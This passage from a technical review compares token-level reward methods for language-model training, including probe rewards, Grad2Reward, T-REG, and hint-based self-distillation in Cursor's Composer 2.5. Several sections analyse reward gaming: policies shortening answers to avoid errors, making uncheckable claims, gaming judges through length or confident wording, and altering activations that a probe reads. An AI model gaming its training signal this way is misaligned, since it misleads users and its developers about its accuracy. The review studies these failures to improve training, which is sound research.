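The choice of annotator also mattered. FactTune, an earlier method that applies ordinary DPO to pairs chosen by FActScore, reached only 56.8% on ANAH-v2's measure. It also scored slightly lower on FActScore's measure than ordinary DPO with pairs chosen by ANAH-v2, which makes it less likely that the difference came only from ANAH-v2's bias towards its own choices.

### Detectors as the source of the reward

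In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) trained a policy with rewards from probes. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search labelled about five million entities in answers from Gemma 3 12B, checking each twice. If the two verdicts differed, the entity counted as having insufficient information. One probe learned to find entities and another to estimate whether each was false.

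When the second of these probes gives an entity a score of 0.7 or more, the policy receives a separate prompt to maintain, retract or correct the claim. It writes a short reply, and one of two further probes estimates the probability that the correction or retraction succeeded. That estimate supplies the reward, which can reach 0.95 for a correction but only about 0.62 for a retraction. Each reply gets a single score, and the probes don't penalise the false tokens directly.

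The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the policy's text. If they read the policy's own activations, training could change those activations to raise the score while leaving the text as false as before. With a frozen copy, the policy can raise its reward only by changing its text. False text might still score well, but after training the probes remained good at picking the best of 32 replies.

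In a student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) got the opposite result. Their probe could identify correct arithmetic almost perfectly in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but performance collapsed when they added the probe to the reward. Their model and task were very different from Goodfire's, so this is more a warning about using probes as rewards than evidence against Goodfire's result.

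Probes are also far cheaper than searching during training. Prasad and colleagues put the cost of computing rewards for the first 300 steps at $3,818 with probes, compared with at least $344,064 for Gemini with search. These figures exclude the cost of labelling the probes' training data, which would have been roughly $60,000 at the same price per search, though developers can reuse the labels.

The paper's headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but most of it depends on running the probes while the model answers.

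- The trained policy on its own produced 10% fewer false entities.
- Inserting its corrections and retractions into the answer as it wrote removed another 35% of the original total, because the text that followed contained fewer errors.
- The remaining 13% were errors that the policy corrected or withdrew, minus the new ones it introduced.

Much of the second part needs no training. According to Goodfire's companion article, *Features as Rewards*, inserting the untrained model's own replies reduced hallucinations by 24.9%. Even in the full system, the probes missed 44% of the hallucinations. Of those they caught, the policy corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled the rest.

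Training also made the policy more likely to abandon true claims that the probes wrongly flagged. Before training, it maintained these claims in 29% to 44% of cases, depending on the run. Afterwards it almost never did, because it is never rewarded for maintaining a claim. There was about one such false alarm per answer, and each abandoned true claim is counted as a new error in the 58% figure. In one answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the policy first corrected a detail and later said that it knew of no such case. Similar breakdowns affected about 3% of answers.

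Still, the probes gave a better signal than the model's written judgements. In an earlier version of the experiment, Prasad and colleagues used Gemma's written judgements as the reward, and the policy hallucinated more than before.

### What a search can't settle

Some true statements have no source online, so developers must choose how to treat them. Obeso and colleagues count them as hallucinated, so a policy trained on their labels would learn to avoid true but obscure details. Goodfire's count of hallucinations leaves out entities with insufficient information, which made up 11.6% of its training data. A policy could lower that count by making claims that no search can check instead of false claims that a search can refute.

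A source can also be wrong. If a widely copied web page gives the wrong date, the annotator will mark the correct date as false. The human check of Claude's labels might not reveal this, because the human annotator searched the same web. Such errors also affect evaluation when researchers treat a model's labels as the truth. Prasad and colleagues tested their policy with the same Gemini prompts that had produced the training labels, although they also spot-checked more than 500 examples by hand. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses labels from models such as GPT-5 as its ground truth.

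An omission leaves no token to mark, which is also a limitation of Text2Grad's quotations. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures omissions with recall, the share of relevant facts that an answer includes, separately from precision, the share of its claims that are true. Nobody has a complete list of relevant facts, so the reward relies on verified facts that the base model could already state. The reward can teach the policy to include those facts, but it doesn't detect when an answer omits a fact that the base model couldn't state.

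A true statement can also mislead. "Three patients recovered after taking the drug" passes a fact check even if three hundred others did not recover. Irrelevant facts pass too. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) trained a model with a reward only for the share of its claims that were supported. That share rose by 24.7 percentage points, but the trained model's answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's, partly because some of the facts had little to do with the question. Adding a reward for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4% and kept the share of supported claims nearly as high.

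### Does the policy become more accurate or just say less?

A policy can raise the share of its claims that are true by leaving out difficult ones. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a common failure in its experiments, where policies avoided errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers. Rewarding policies for making more claims lengthened the answers but gave the lowest accuracy of the approaches compared.

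A good method should therefore reduce false claims while keeping true ones steady. The table shows both for the methods above. The first row comes from an experiment in which Obeso and colleagues stopped Llama 3.3 70B and substituted "I don't know" whenever a probe score passed 0.5, without training the model to refuse.

| Method | True, before → after | False, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping at a high probe score, per 100 short questions | 21 → 10 | 55 → 9 |
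| Mask-DPO, facts per biography | 16.8 → 12.2 | 31.6 → 15.2 |
| Goodfire's policy without probes, entities per answer | 46.0 → 47.6 (includes unverifiable) | 17.5 → 15.8 |

Stopping the model removed most of the wrong answers but also more than half of the right ones. Mask-DPO's policy also lost both true and false facts. Its biographies contained 43% fewer facts, with false ones falling faster than true ones. FactTune's contained 15.9 true facts and 24.0 false ones, and its score of 38.0% was close to Mask-DPO's 39.4%. Similar scores can therefore come from fuller or safer answers. Mask-DPO did better on questions like those in its training data, where ANAH-v2 counted more true sentences than before and about a third as many false ones.

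Of the three policies, only Goodfire's made about as many claims as before, probably because of how it was rewarded. It earned rewards only for its replies about flagged claims and never for the original answer, so it gained nothing by leaving out a claim. Penalizing false tokens directly would encourage a policy to make fewer claims, and responses did shrink in the TLCR experiments without positive rewards. But the Goodfire policy's own improvement was also the smallest in the table.

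In another experiment, Gu and colleagues gave the model a reference document when it wrote the preferred answers but not when it wrote the rejected ones. This should have made the preferred answers better, but training on them lowered the share of true sentences from 49.2% to 39.4%. The trained model wrote more than twice as many sentences as before, and most of them were false. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the two prompts. The model may also have learned to write in as much detail as if it had a source, even when it had none.

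## Grad2Reward: token scores from a judge's gradients

In the methods so far, a model had to learn or decide which parts of a response were good or bad. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a judge that reads the whole response and only answers True or False to one criterion. Software then works backwards through the judge's network to estimate how much each token contributed to that answer. The method is meant for tasks such as medical advice, where a developer can list what a good response should contain but has no reference solution.

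### From a verdict to token rewards

Each question comes with a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. A response earns a criterion's weight if the judge answers True. Criteria for undesirable features, such as verbosity, have negative weights. Ordinary rubric-based training adds up the earned weights and gives every token in the response the same total.

Grad2Reward divides each weight among the tokens. At its input, the judge represents every token as a list of numbers called an embedding, $e_t$. The token's score is

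$$b_t = e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t} \log p(z \mid x, y, c)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge gives verdict $z$ on criterion $c$ after reading question $x$ and response $y$. The gradient measures how the log-probability responds to a small change in the embedding. Multiplying it by the embedding estimates how far the log-probability would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, roughly as if the token were blank. One backward pass gives the scores for all tokens, whereas blanking them one at a time would require a separate run of the judge for each.

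A softmax then turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and each token receives its share of the criterion's weight $w$:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(b_t/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(b_k/\tau)}, \qquad r_t = w\,\alpha_t$$

A lower temperature $\tau$ concentrates the reward on fewer tokens. When there are several criteria, the software adds up each token's rewards and divides by the sum of the positive weights.

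Whether Grad2Reward can locate an error depends on the rubric's wording, because the software computes shares only for criteria that the judge marks True. If a response fails the criterion "gives the correct year", it misses the reward, but no token gets a penalty. The same response would satisfy "gives a wrong year", and if that criterion had a negative weight, the penalty would go to the tokens that led to the verdict.

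Each token gets credit for its own reward plus the rewards of all later tokens. GRPO then turns these sums into advantages, using the mean and standard deviation over every token in the group, as in CAPO.

### A four-token example

Suppose the criterion is "gives the correct year", with a weight of 1, and the policy writes "It fell in 1989". If the embedding of "1989" is (2, 1) and its gradient is (0.8, 0.4), the token's score is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.4 = 2. The table uses assumed scores for the other tokens and a temperature of 1. The group's only other response is "It fell in 1987", which the judge marks False.

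| Token | Score | Share of reward | Reward from here on | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0 | 8% | 1.00 | +1.43 |
| fell | 1 | 22% | 0.92 | +1.23 |
| in | 0 | 8% | 0.69 | +0.69 |
| 1989 | 2 | 61% | 0.61 | +0.50 |
| Each token of the wrong answer | none | none | 0 | −0.96 |

The year earns the largest share but gets the smallest advantage in the correct answer, because the earlier tokens also get credit for it. Under ordinary GRPO, the updates to "It fell in" would cancel, but here they don't. The method helps more when the decisive token comes early, since the words after it stop getting credit for it. But those later words can lose too much credit. If the scores had been 2, 1, 0 and 0, the last two tokens of the correct answer would have had negative advantages, −0.12 and −0.37. Subtracting a separate average for each position would reduce this problem.

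The scores also shrink as the judge becomes more confident, because the gradient of $\log p$ contains the factor $1-p$ when the judge chooses between True and False. If the judge in the table was 50% sure, a judge that was 99% sure but otherwise responded to the tokens in the same way would give scores 50 times smaller. The year's share would fall from 61% to 26%, barely more than an even split. So at a fixed temperature, the responses the judge is most sure are correct get the least informative token rewards.

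### Results, and a mislabelled baseline

Zhang and colleagues trained three policies with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, each judged by a frozen copy of itself from before training. The questions came from two medical sets, HealthBench and RaR-Medicine, and two scientific sets, ResearchQA and RaR-Science. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, graded answers to 500 test questions from each set. RuscaRL, the stronger baseline, rewards whole responses and also uses the rubric to guide the policy's exploration. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

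| Training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 36.2 |
| GRPO | 39.5 | 32.7 | 53.1 | 41.6 |
| RuscaRL | 40.7 | 34.3 | 53.9 | 44.1 |
| Gradient size only (L1 norm) | 38.7 | 33.1 | 55.6 | 37.8 |
| Gradient size only (L2 norm) | 38.0 | 34.5 | 54.9 | 40.0 |
| Grad2Reward | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 |

On average, Grad2Reward scored 2.9 points above GRPO for this policy, 2.0 for Llama 3.2 3B and 3.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. It beat RuscaRL by 0.9 to 1.5 points. On the two medical sets, it matched GRPO's performance with a little over half as many training steps. The tables don't show how much results varied between runs, but Grad2Reward beat GRPO on every set with every policy, both with the original grader and with a second one from Mistral.

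The two rows in the middle replace the score with the size of the gradient and leave the rest of the method unchanged. These variants averaged 41.3 and 41.9, about the same as GRPO's 41.7. Spreading the reward over tokens therefore did nothing by itself, and the gain came from the particular scores that Grad2Reward computes. According to the paper, both variants clearly beat GRPO, which would mean that dense rewards help even when the attribution is crude, but the row labelled GRPO in that comparison repeats the untrained model's scores. The corrected comparison is better evidence for Grad2Reward's scores than the paper's interpretation, though a run with the shares shuffled among the tokens would have tested them more directly.

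Replacing the 1.5-billion-parameter judge with Qwen3-30B raised the average only from 44.6 to 45.3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a policy can improve from its own judgements, without a stronger model. But if the gradients identified what was good about a response, a judge 20 times larger should have done so noticeably better. The criteria may be easy enough for a small model to apply, or the gradients may reflect something cruder that small and large judges share.

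### Scores from probabilities instead of gradients

A model's token probabilities can also supply scores, without a verdict. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, gave a model a question and an answer, and prompted it to rewrite the answer. One prompt asked for a version that was more helpful, correct, coherent and concise, and the other for the opposite. Instead of generating the rewrites, they measured how probable each token of the original answer was under the two prompts. The token's reward is

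$$\hat r_t = \frac{p_{\text{better}}}{p_{\text{better}}+p_{\text{worse}}} - 0.5$$

If "1989" has a probability of 0.6 under the first prompt and 0.2 under the second, it earns 0.6/0.8 − 0.5 = 0.25. Both prompts are instructions for a close rewrite, so most ordinary words should score near zero. If the model has wrongly learned that the wall fell in 1987, it would reward that year instead. The prompts are generic, unlike the hints in Cursor's Composer 2.5, which address a particular error.

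Zhou and colleagues didn't trust these rewards enough to train on them alone, so they kept the DPO loss and added a term that makes tokens with positive rewards more probable and tokens with negative rewards less probable. The term gets less weight once the policy separates the preferred response from the rejected one. For Llama 3 8B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 47.0% to 50.8%, and the score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 35.9% to 40.3%. When the added term had the same weight for every pair, the results were 48.0% and 35.1%, so most of the gain depended on the weighting.

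*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) scores tokens without any instruction about quality. A separate, frozen model called the verifier reads the response, and each token's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives it. A token with a probability of 0.9 gets −0.1, and one with a probability of 0.1 gets −2.3. GRPO then compares the rewards at each position across eight responses, so the tenth token of one is compared with the tenth token of the others. If one is "the" and another is a correct but hard-to-predict date, "the" will usually get the higher reward.

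With a Gemma model as the verifier, policies of about a billion parameters trained this way beat their starting versions in 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons. Gorbett and Shirazi's policy won only 44.0% of comparisons with a DPO-trained version of the same model, a clear loss over 805 prompts, though they say the method matches DPO. In a control, a verifier with random weights still produced a 55.8% win rate over the starting model, compared with 70.0% for the best verifiers, so most of the improvement came from what the verifier had learned.

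Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that the reward favours text to which the verifier assigns high probability, and such text can be false. Asked for the capital of Australia, the original Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct answered only "Canberra". After training, it added, in the style of an encyclopedia, the false claims that Canberra is the country's largest city, lies on the northern coast and has over three million people.

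### Do gradients find the tokens that mattered?

Grad2Reward works only if its scores identify the tokens that influenced the judge's verdict and those tokens are what made the response good. There is some support for the first condition. In *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) sampled 500 solutions, replaced tokens with the policy's second choice, let the policy finish each solution, and checked whether the final answer was still correct. Gradient scores identified more of the pivotal tokens than entropy did, but fewer than blanking each token to see how the answer changed.

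The methods ranked in the same order when used for training. With Qwen2.5-7B, gradient scores raised the average on mathematics tests from 51.3 to 53.2 and blanking raised it to 53.7, while random weights left it at 51.1. Training took 1.4 times as much computation as GRPO with gradients and 4.2 times as much with blanking. But these scores measure how tokens affect a solution's own final answer, which is either right or wrong, whereas a judge's verdict on medical advice is much less certain to reflect quality.

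Even in mathematics, some of a token's influence has nothing to do with its meaning. *GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) found that gradient scores peak at the beginning and end of a solution "regardless of their semantic content". The opening words can affect every later token, and the closing words are next to the answer. The formatting mark that opens the final answer could also score highly, so *GRAIL* resets its weight by hand to avoid rewarding formatting.

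Their scores were also much more useful in failed solutions than in successful ones. With Qwen3-4B, ordinary GRPO averaged 55.2. Using the scores only in wrong solutions raised this to 58.9, and using them only in correct ones lowered it to 53.3. Pala and colleagues suggest that a failure occurs at a specific point in a solution, whereas many steps contribute to a success. If the same is true with rubrics, it is a problem for Grad2Reward, which mostly divides credit for criteria that a response has met.

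Using a zero embedding as the blank is also questionable. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies almost the same formula to a process reward model, in a method called P2T. Rewarding whole steps gave the policy an average of 50.6 on mathematics tests. Dividing each step's reward among its tokens raised this to 53.8 when the blank was a padding token, which the reward model had seen in training, but only to 51.4 with a zero embedding. With an end-of-turn token, the average was 50.3. The quality of the token rewards can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of blank.

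A blank may be the wrong thing to compare a token with. "It fell in 1987" looks more complete than "It fell in", so "1987" may push a judge towards True relative to a blank, even though "1989" would push it further. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares a token with the alternatives that the policy might have written in its place. It estimates whether the planned update, which moves probability between these alternatives, would raise the reward model's score, and gives more weight to tokens where it would.

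With Qwen3-14B, this raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 37.4% under GRPO to 49.6%. P2T reached 36.4% in the same experiment, perhaps partly because it was designed for mathematical steps. When Hu and colleagues shuffled their weights among the tokens of each response, the win rate fell to 32.6%, so the placement of the weights mattered. Even a better comparison only predicts what the reward model will score highly, regardless of what causes the high score.

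### When the judge responds to length or confidence

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that judges favour long answers, and names expressed confidence and sycophancy as the features most likely to accompany length in reward models. Rubrics don't remove this bias. In one study the paper cites, 90.2% of the rubric weight was on criteria that require something to be present. Longer answers to the same question met more of these criteria, but there was no such pattern for criteria that require something to be absent.

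Grad2Reward limits one exploit. Each criterion's shares add up to 1, so a response can't gain extra reward just by adding tokens, as it could in the TLCR experiments without negative rewards. But if the judge answers True for a longer response when it wouldn't for a shorter one, the longer response still earns more, and the softmax divides that reward among its tokens. No particular token is responsible for the length, so the shares will wrongly credit specific tokens for its effect.

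Confident wording is easier to locate. Suppose a judge accepts "It definitely fell in 1987" mainly because of "definitely". Accurate gradients will give that word most of the reward because it swayed the judge, even though it doesn't make the answer any more correct. A response-level reward would also teach the policy to add such words, but probably more slowly.

The example Zhang and colleagues chose to illustrate their method shows how a reader can make the same mistake. A traveller asks which drug to take against malaria. The Grad2Reward policy's answer is nearly twice as long as the baseline's and has seven numbered sections. It says chloroquine doesn't work against *Plasmodium falciparum*, one of the two main malaria parasites it names, but a few lines later it says chloroquine works against most strains of malaria. The paper praises the answer for its accuracy. One example can't establish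 that the token rewards caused the contradiction, but a judge that responds to organisation could easily overlook it.

### Why a person can't easily check the scores

If a critic quotes "fell in 1987" and explains that the wall fell in 1989, a person can look up the date. A gradient score might give "fell" 0.4% of the reward for one criterion and 0.1% for another, with no reason attached. The judge isn't prompted for an explanation during training, although the test grader is. A person can still check whether a response meets a criterion, but not whether the reward for meeting it went to the right words.

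Deleting a word and running the judge again can show whether the word's score matches its effect on the judge, but not whether the word deserved the reward, because scores from a biased judge would pass too. Checking that requires a person to decide which words made the answer good before seeing the scores. Zhou and colleagues knew of no benchmark for this in 2024, and their evidence that T-REG improved token rewards consisted of three examples.

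## Composer 2.5: written hints at the point of error

Unlike a gradient score, a written hint is something a person can read and check. Cursor used such hints to train Composer 2.5, a coding model it released in May 2026. One final reward still applies to each run, which can last hundreds of thousands of tokens, but a hint adds a second training signal at a single turn where the model went wrong. (A turn is one message from the model, including any tool call.)

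The technique is a form of on-policy self-distillation. Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model's token probabilities. It is on-policy when the teacher scores text that the student wrote. In self-distillation, the same model is both student and teacher, but it is given extra information only when it acts as the teacher.

### From a hint to a loss

In Cursor's example of the nonexistent tool, the model gets the error "Tool not found" and carries on. For training, Cursor inserts a hint into the context of the faulty turn, beginning "Reminder: Available tools" and followed by the list. The model with this hint is the teacher, and the same model without it is the student. Training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's, for that turn only. As a formula, the loss is

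$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hint}} = \sum_{t \in \text{turn}} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h, c, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $h$ is the context before the turn, $c$ is the hint and $y_{<t}$ is what the model had already written in the turn. The KL divergence between distributions $p$ and $q$, the measure behind the KL penalty, is the sum of $p\log(p/q)$ over all possible next tokens. It is zero wherever the hint changes nothing. Training holds the teacher's distribution fixed. Cursor describes the loss only in words, so putting the teacher first is an assumption, and some papers put the student first.

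Cursor adds this loss to its usual reinforcement learning objective. *RISED* (2026), which trains agents in a similar way, writes the sum as $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{SD}}$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on self-distillation. The teacher needs just one extra forward pass because it only scores existing text.

### A missing tool, with made-up numbers

Suppose the model calls `search_files`, which doesn't exist, when `grep` would have worked. The probabilities in the table are invented, and each tool name counts as one token. The last two columns show how strongly each method pushes a token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

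| Next token | Without the hint | With the hint | Push from a −1 label | Push from the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_files` | 0.60 | 0.05 | −0.40 | −0.55 |
| `grep` | 0.25 | 0.80 | +0.25 | +0.55 |
| `read_file` | 0.10 | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |
| All others together | 0.05 | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |

The hint pushes each token up or down by the teacher's probability minus the student's. A −1 label raises every alternative in proportion to its current probability, as with the wrong date in the Berlin Wall example, so it pushes up `read_file` as well. If `grep` had started at 1%, the label would have pushed it up by only 0.01, whereas a hint that raised the teacher's probability of `grep` to 80% would push it up by 0.79. A +1 label could help only after the policy had happened to choose `grep`.

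Almost all of the correction falls on the tool's name, because the teacher scores the student's own text. After `search_files`, it is scoring the arguments of a call the student should not have made. A false hint can do more harm than a misplaced −1, because it raises the probability of one particular wrong token.

### What Cursor's post leaves out

Cursor doesn't explain who or what writes the hints, or how it finds the faulty turns. When the model calls a tool that isn't available, software could do both, since the error message identifies the turn and the list of tools already exists. But Cursor also used the method on coding style and communication, where a person or a model has to decide which turns were bad and what would have been better. Those judgments may be inaccurate, like any other label.

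Cursor's post includes no comparison of training with and without hints. Composer 2.5 starts from the same checkpoint as Composer 2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but Cursor also trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks and in more complex environments. Its improvement over Composer 2 therefore isn't evidence that the hints in particular helped.

*Productionizing self-distillation methods* (Sallade and Scharfstein, 2026) describes how Applied Compute, which trains custom models for businesses, also uses the technique to reduce tool-call failures and correct specific mistakes in long runs. The article notes that agents in use already generate feedback, such as retries, corrected tool calls and users' clarifications. This feedback could be used both to locate an error and to write the hint.

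### Written feedback against a bare score

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* supplies some of the missing comparisons, although its method works on whole answers. Llama 3.1 8B answered a question, Qwen3-235B wrote a critique, and Llama revised its answer. In the RLTF-SD version, training then made the revised answer more likely in response to the question alone.

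The advantage of a revised answer is its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If every first attempt failed and every revision succeeded, each revision gets an advantage of +1. GRPO would normally compare the revisions only with one another, which would give them all zero. A second version, RLTF-FM, trains the model to predict the critique as well as to earn rewards. The table shows first-attempt scores, without feedback.

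| Test | GRPO | GRPO on both attempts | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves, % | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest path, % | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, % | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| Story writing, 1 to 10 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

In Knights and Knaves puzzles, the solver must work out who is lying. The second column shows that putting critiques in the context isn't enough, because the policy mostly learns to use a critique when it has one. The exception was one puzzle type, on which training on both attempts raised the score from 12.5% to 95.0%. RLTF-SD also did worse when it received only a sentence stating whether the answer was correct instead of a critique, so the content of the feedback mattered.

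The gains were large on puzzles like those in training and small in mathematics. The critic was about 30 times the size of the policy, so some of the improvement may come from knowledge the smaller model gained from the larger one through the critiques. Because each revised answer gets a single advantage, the study doesn't test whether confining the feedback to one turn helps.

### Does the teacher react at the error?

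Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, tested whether a teacher's probabilities change where the mistake is. They had a model mark the faulty sentences in wrong solutions and kept only the marks that two judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, both accepted. They measured how extra information changed the teacher's probabilities in the 20 tokens after the first error, and compared this with the change at similar places after correct sentences.

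The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B on Knights and Knaves, in standard deviations. A useful teacher should have a positive number in the first column, meaning it reacts more at the error, and a negative number in the second, meaning it makes the student's text there less likely.

| What the teacher reads | Reaction at the error | Change in the student's text |
|---|---|---|
| The correct solution | −0.17 | +0.11 |
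| A critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75 | −0.62 |
| A critique by Qwen3-1.7B itself | +0.16 | −0.07 |

The teacher in the first row saw the same correct solution that GPT-5.2 used to write its critiques, so it had the information it needed to find the errors. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding an error requires comparing the response with the correct solution, which a model can do while writing a critique but not while only scoring text. GPT-5.2 also helped choose the error sentences, which could favour its own critiques. But on *ProcessBench*, where human experts marked the errors, the teacher again located them when given critiques but not when given correct solutions.

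Each critique quoted the faulty sentence and gave a reason. When the critique contained only the quotation, the change in the student's text shrank from −0.62 to −0.16. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher it became +0.21, so quoting the error without a reason made the faulty reasoning more likely. A hint evidently has to explain what is wrong or what to do instead. Cursor's list of tools does this, but a hint such as "this call was a mistake" might not.

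Maniparambil and colleagues also trained Olmo-3-7B on 320 puzzles, applying the critique's signal only to the quoted sentence and the 50 tokens after it. This is the closest published counterpart to Cursor's one-turn loss. On puzzles larger than those in training, accuracy rose from 50.9% with GRPO to 56.4%. A method whose teacher read only the correct solution reached 56.7%, even though such teachers had failed to locate errors in the earlier test. A teacher can therefore help for reasons that have little to do with finding the error. Using both methods gave 60.6%.

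*Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) also supports targeting errors. It compared 16 kinds of extra information across three agent benchmarks and three student models. The concentration of the teacher's signal on steps with errors was a better predictor of how much the student would learn than how much the information helped the teacher solve the task, which was an unreliable predictor.

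### When the hint changes the wrong tokens

A hint rarely affects only the faulty token. A hint that lists tools may also lead the teacher to mention the list, explain its choice at greater length or use a different format, and the loss trains the student to do the same. Confining the loss to one turn limits this but doesn't prevent it. In the made-up example, the tool's name adds about 0.8 to the loss. If the hint makes each of 300 other tokens in the turn add 0.01, together they add 3.

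Students do pick up such habits. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) found that students referred to "the given solution" in tests where they had none, because their teachers had read one. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, describes experiments in which giving the teacher extra information lowered the scores of models that reason at length by up to 17% (relative), although the same information helped ordinary instruction-tuned models. The teacher can also get worse during training, since it is the same model as the student. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) gives this as one reason self-distillation from feedback sometimes deteriorates late in a run.

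One remedy is to train on only some of the tokens. *Bringing Capabilities in Distribution via Relevance-Masked Self-Distillation* (Feng and Vaid, 2026) uses a language model to judge which tokens are relevant. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) selects tokens by how the hint changes the teacher's certainty.

Hong and colleagues trained judge models to compare two responses, write out their reasoning and choose the better response. The teacher also read a sentence or two in which a human annotator explained the preference. In 102 examples, the passages where the judge named and defined its criteria made up 16.7% of the tokens but 44.4% of the loss. The loss per token was therefore higher in these passages, where the explanation was most relevant, but more than half of the total loss fell elsewhere.

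For each token, they calculated the entropy shift

$$\Delta H_t = H(\text{student}) - H(\text{teacher})$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the next-token probabilities. A positive shift means that the explanation made the teacher more certain. In one case, an explanation containing "correctly includes" led the teacher to put 97% on "Correctness" as the next criterion. A negative shift means that the explanation reopened a choice. One student had put 83% on "Originality", but the explanation stressed verifiable details, and the teacher spread its probability over alternatives such as "Correctness" and "Fidelity". Hong and colleagues suggest that the first kind of signal teaches a particular phrase and the second the idea behind it, so they kept only the 30% of tokens with the lowest shift.

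The table shows the accuracy of judges based on Qwen3-30B. The average covers two benchmarks, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. The chat column comes from RM-Bench and the mathematics column from RewardBench 2. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, here rewards only a correct verdict.

| Training | Average | Chat | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 80.3 | 74.1 | 87.4 |
| Self-distillation, all tokens | 80.2 | 76.7 | 81.4 |
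| Random 30% of tokens | 79.6 | 75.1 | 82.0 |
| 30% with the highest shift | 79.2 | 75.4 | 85.6 |
| 30% with the lowest shift | 82.5 | 80.5 | 84.2 |

Without selection, the explanations improved the chat score but not the average score. The random control shows that the improvement didn't come from training on fewer tokens. It is less certain that the mask prevents memorising phrases, though judges trained with it used a wider range of criteria.

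The same mask would be a poor choice for the missing tool. Where one answer is right, as with a tool name, the hint is meant to make the teacher more certain. It does so here, lowering entropy from about 1.03 to 0.71, but this positive shift would almost certainly put the tool's name among the 70% of tokens that the mask discards.

### ADRS: checking the teacher against success

Another safeguard is to check whether the teacher's preferences correlate with success. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, University of Science and Technology of China and Alibaba, 2026) does this in a method called ADRS. The teacher in ADRS reads a "skill", a document of advice for the type of task, rather than a hint about one error.

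The method takes the teacher's log-probability for each token and subtracts the average for the turn, so the scores in a turn add up to zero. It then compares several runs at the same task. If $d$ is the average return of the runs the teacher was confident about minus that of the runs it wasn't, the scores are multiplied by a gate

$$m = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2d}}$$

which is 0.88 for $d=1$, 0.5 for $d=0$ and 0.12 for $d=-1$. The gate weakens an unreliable teacher but never silences it. Finally, ADRS adds the result to the run's GRPO advantage:

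$$A_t = A_{\text{run}} + \eta Z_t$$

Here $\eta$ sets the teacher's influence, and $Z_t$ is the gated score, standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over all tokens in the task's runs.

By these formulas, the gate has practically no effect in the GRPO version. All runs of a task share one value of $m$, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels $m$, and gates of 0.12 and 0.88 give the same $Z_t$. The gate can matter in a version built on GiGPO, which also compares individual steps, because the gate's value can then differ within a task.

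The scores also favour predictable words. Suppose a skill raises the probability of the right action from 0.3 to 0.6, while the word "to" stays at 0.99. If these were the only two tokens in the turn, the action would score −0.25 and "to" would score +0.25. This is because ADRS compares each token with its neighbours rather than with the student's probability for the same token.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report large gains. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, a 3-billion-parameter model succeeded 94.5% of the time with their method, compared with 75.0% with GRPO and 84.4% with the best competing method. In a separate test with GiGPO, the teacher's scores raised success from 82.8% to 87.5%, and adding the gate raised it to 89.8%, a difference of three tasks out of 128.

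### An independent comparison

These gains did not carry over well to other models. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with ten self-distillation methods on four agent benchmarks, using Qwen3.5 models of three sizes. GRPO averaged 49.7 over the twelve settings. Only two of the ten methods averaged higher, at 54.3 and 51.3, and ADRS was not one of them. With the smallest model on ALFWorld, ADRS had a success rate of 13.0%, compared with 28.5% for GRPO.

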